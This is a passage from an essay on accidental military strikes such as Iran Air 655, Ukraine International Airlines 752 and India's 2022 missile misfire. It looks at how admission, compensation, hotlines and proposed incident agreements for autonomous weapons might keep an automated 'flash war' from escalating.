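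Iran first sought a condemnation from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, and was unhappy with the result, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. In May 1989 it sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled before any hearing, and the court closed the case on 22 February 1996, more than seven and a half years after the shooting (International Court of Justice, 1996).

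In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States recognised a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret, but didn't accept legal responsibility. It paid $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim. The two governments agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent.

Even then, the two governments described the payment differently. According to The Spokesman-Review, the other $70 million was for unrelated banking claims and went into accounts that covered private American claims against Iran and Iran's costs at the tribunal that heard them. Washington said the Iranian government would receive none of the money. Tehran announced it as a payment to Iran, and its news agency said that $30 million was for the lost aircraft, which American officials denied. This vagueness may have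 made the deal easier for both sides to accept. An exchange that cancels a trade can't be vague in this way, because both traders can see the same figures.

According to Cox, Iranians still believe that the Vincennes fired deliberately.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On the morning of 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were expecting American retaliation. Iran had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. At 6:14 a.m. the Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

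Iran denied responsibility for downing the plane for days and admitted it only after Western intelligence and international pressure had made denial difficult, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran announces payments of US$150,000 to each family*. Dawn's *Tehran to pay $150,000 to every family of downed plane victims* reports that Iran's aviation authority named a misaligned radar as the key human error. At $150,000 per victim, payments for all 176 would total $26.4 million. Some families have accepted the money, according to a statement by Iran's embassy in Ukraine in Ukrinform's *Iran begins paying compensation to families of those killed*.

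Money hasn't settled the matter. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which act together as the International Coordination and Response Group, also want a public apology, a full account of what happened and assurances that Iran has reviewed its air defences, according to Global Affairs Canada. In October 2023 the group said the two sides were too far apart to negotiate (International Coordination and Response Group, 2023).

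The legal cases show how slowly states move when one disputes who may judge it. Proceedings on the merits of the four countries' complaint to the International Court of Justice have been stalled since January 2025, when Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction, according to PS752 Justice, a website about the victims' cause. The International Court of Justice (2025) gave the four until May 2025 to answer that challenge. They had also complained to ICAO, whose council rejected Iran's objections, and Iran appealed that decision to the court. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2026) reported that the four filed their written reply on 27 March 2026, more than six years after the shooting.

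Iran also ran the investigation into its own missile strike. The victims' families campaigned for six and a half years to change the international rules on air accident investigations, and Radio Farda (2026) reports that their association has announced that the rules will change.

Flight 752 is good evidence of how hard it is to make up for a mistaken attack. It is weak evidence of whether the victim of one will refrain from retaliating, because the four countries were never likely to attack Iran over an airliner and nearly half the dead were Iranian.

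### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile crossed into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres from the border. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged some property.

Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident the next day. India acknowledged it on 11 March, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the launch deeply regrettable. Pakistan didn't retaliate, but it asked for a joint investigation and wanted to know why India hadn't told it at once, since the two armies have a hotline. India declined the joint inquiry, held its own, and dismissed three air force officers that August.

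This case is the closest of the three to the start of a flash war, because one nuclear power's weapon struck another's territory by mistake. It is also the mildest, since a single missile with no warhead made little sense as the opening of a war. Petrov doubted an attack of only five missiles for the same reason.

### What kept the peace

| | Flight 655, 1988 | Flight 752, 2020 | Indian missile, 2022 |
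|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired by mistake | Two missiles | Two missiles | One missile without a warhead |
| Deaths | 290 | 176 | None |
| Admission | Soon afterwards, with errors about the ship's position | After three days | After two days |
| Payment | $61.8 million to heirs, in 1996 | $150,000 offered for each victim | No deaths to compensate |
| Dispute | Settled after more than seven years | Still before courts in 2026 | No joint inquiry |

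Admission, payment, restraint and time all helped, but at different points. Pakistan held back for two days before India admitted anything. The admission then gave Pakistan a reason to keep holding back, and the dismissals made India's explanation somewhat more credible. The American payment to Iranian families came far too late to affect what Iran did in 1988. At the time, Iran was about to begin a ceasefire with Iraq, which gave it a strong reason not to start another war.

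In the early days, restraint and time mattered most. Restraint was possible because each mistake ended after one or two missiles, so nobody had to decide whether to hold back while more were still arriving.

A flash war would take this away. In the earlier example, two automated defences fired nearly 180 missiles in under two minutes. A's first ten launches were mistakes, and the rest on both sides were replies to real missiles. A could honestly admit its mistake, but B would have to believe the admission even though A's other launches looked exactly like an attack. Each government would also have to explain deaths to its public, whereas Pakistan had none to explain.

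If the firing stopped, time might still help. Money would hardly be an obstacle, since compensating the families of ten warships with 300 people each at the rate of the 1996 settlement would cost about $750 million, less than the price of one modern destroyer. But governments might not agree on who owed it, given that four countries and Iran haven't agreed about two missiles in six years.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

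States have prepared for some accidents by setting up hotlines, such as the one between Washington and Moscow, that let leaders explain themselves before the other side acts. Hotlines help only if leaders use them, and India did not call Pakistan in time after accidentally firing a missile into its territory in 2022.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of close and sometimes dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required crews to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks, and it set up regular meetings where naval officers could raise complaints. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

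The agreement does not cover drones the way it covers crewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* notes that this would have broken the agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew.

Horowitz is among those who have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States would tell one another when they deploy such systems, so that after an accident the other side would have less reason to suspect an attack. This would help because software makes it very hard to show that an accident was unintended. But nobody can see from outside how autonomous a weapon is, and Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Governments may also fear that sharing details would help a rival improve its own weapons. He thinks the easiest measures would be those that make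 weapons safer without making them more effective, like the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

The idea of an incidents agreement for autonomous systems has attracted more recommendations than commitments. CNAS (2021), the think tank where Scharre worked, cited the 1972 agreement as a precedent for limiting the risks of military AI. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" was feasible. One workshop participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) looked at such measures for drones in Asia and the Pacific. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for an agreement, because the technology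 is ready to use but can still be shaped. Horowitz's article of spring 2026 still describes an autonomous incidents agreement as only a possibility.

It might also fail in a full-blown crisis. According to War on the Rocks, scenario exercises suggest that confidence-building measures, the general term for such steps, may be ineffective at that point. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* suggests that the United States and China prepare for such failures too, with some measures to make AI-powered military crises less likely and others to limit the harm if one happens.

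### Whether governments have more reason to stop than sellers do

On 6 May 2010 a trader who sold early avoided the rest of the fall. With thousands of accounts in the market, no single trader could end the crash by refusing to sell, so each had good reason to sell even if all of them would have preferred calm. A war that neither side wants is different because there are only two main players, each knows that its own decision matters, and shooting first doesn't get either of them out of the war. Horowitz bases his case for agreements between rivals on their shared interest in avoiding such a war.

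The objection is strong, but how strong depends on what a government expects to happen if it keeps firing after the other side stops. Suppose both sides value peace at 0, full war at −100, and stopping alone while the enemy continues at −120. If they value continuing alone at 10, each side does better to continue whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Velez-Green feared between two cyber forces. A phone call wouldn't solve it, because each side would gain by promising to stop and then breaking its word.

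Now suppose continuing alone would mean a loss of 10, because a small victory isn't worth a lasting enemy. Each side then prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop, and with these numbers it must be more than two-thirds sure. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A hotline or a quick admission can help a great deal because it makes each side more confident that the other will stop, and neither has a reason to lie. The Iranian order to the speedboats and Pakistan's restraint in 2022 look more like this game, although Iran and Pakistan could also have held back because they were weaker or had other worries.

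Most unwanted wars probably resemble the assurance game, at least at first, but there are serious exceptions. A government that thinks war is coming anyway may see a gain in striking first, as with Altmann and Sauer's drone swarms, which must be used or lost. A long battle can also change the payoffs, as each side's losses make its leaders less willing to settle for what they had before.

Governments are also the ones with an interest in stopping, but they can act on it only once they know what is happening. A drone's software will not act on that interest unless somebody has written a limit into it. In the exchange of 180 missiles, both sides would have nearly emptied their launchers before anyone in either capital picked up a telephone, and the leaders' first real decision would be whether to reload.
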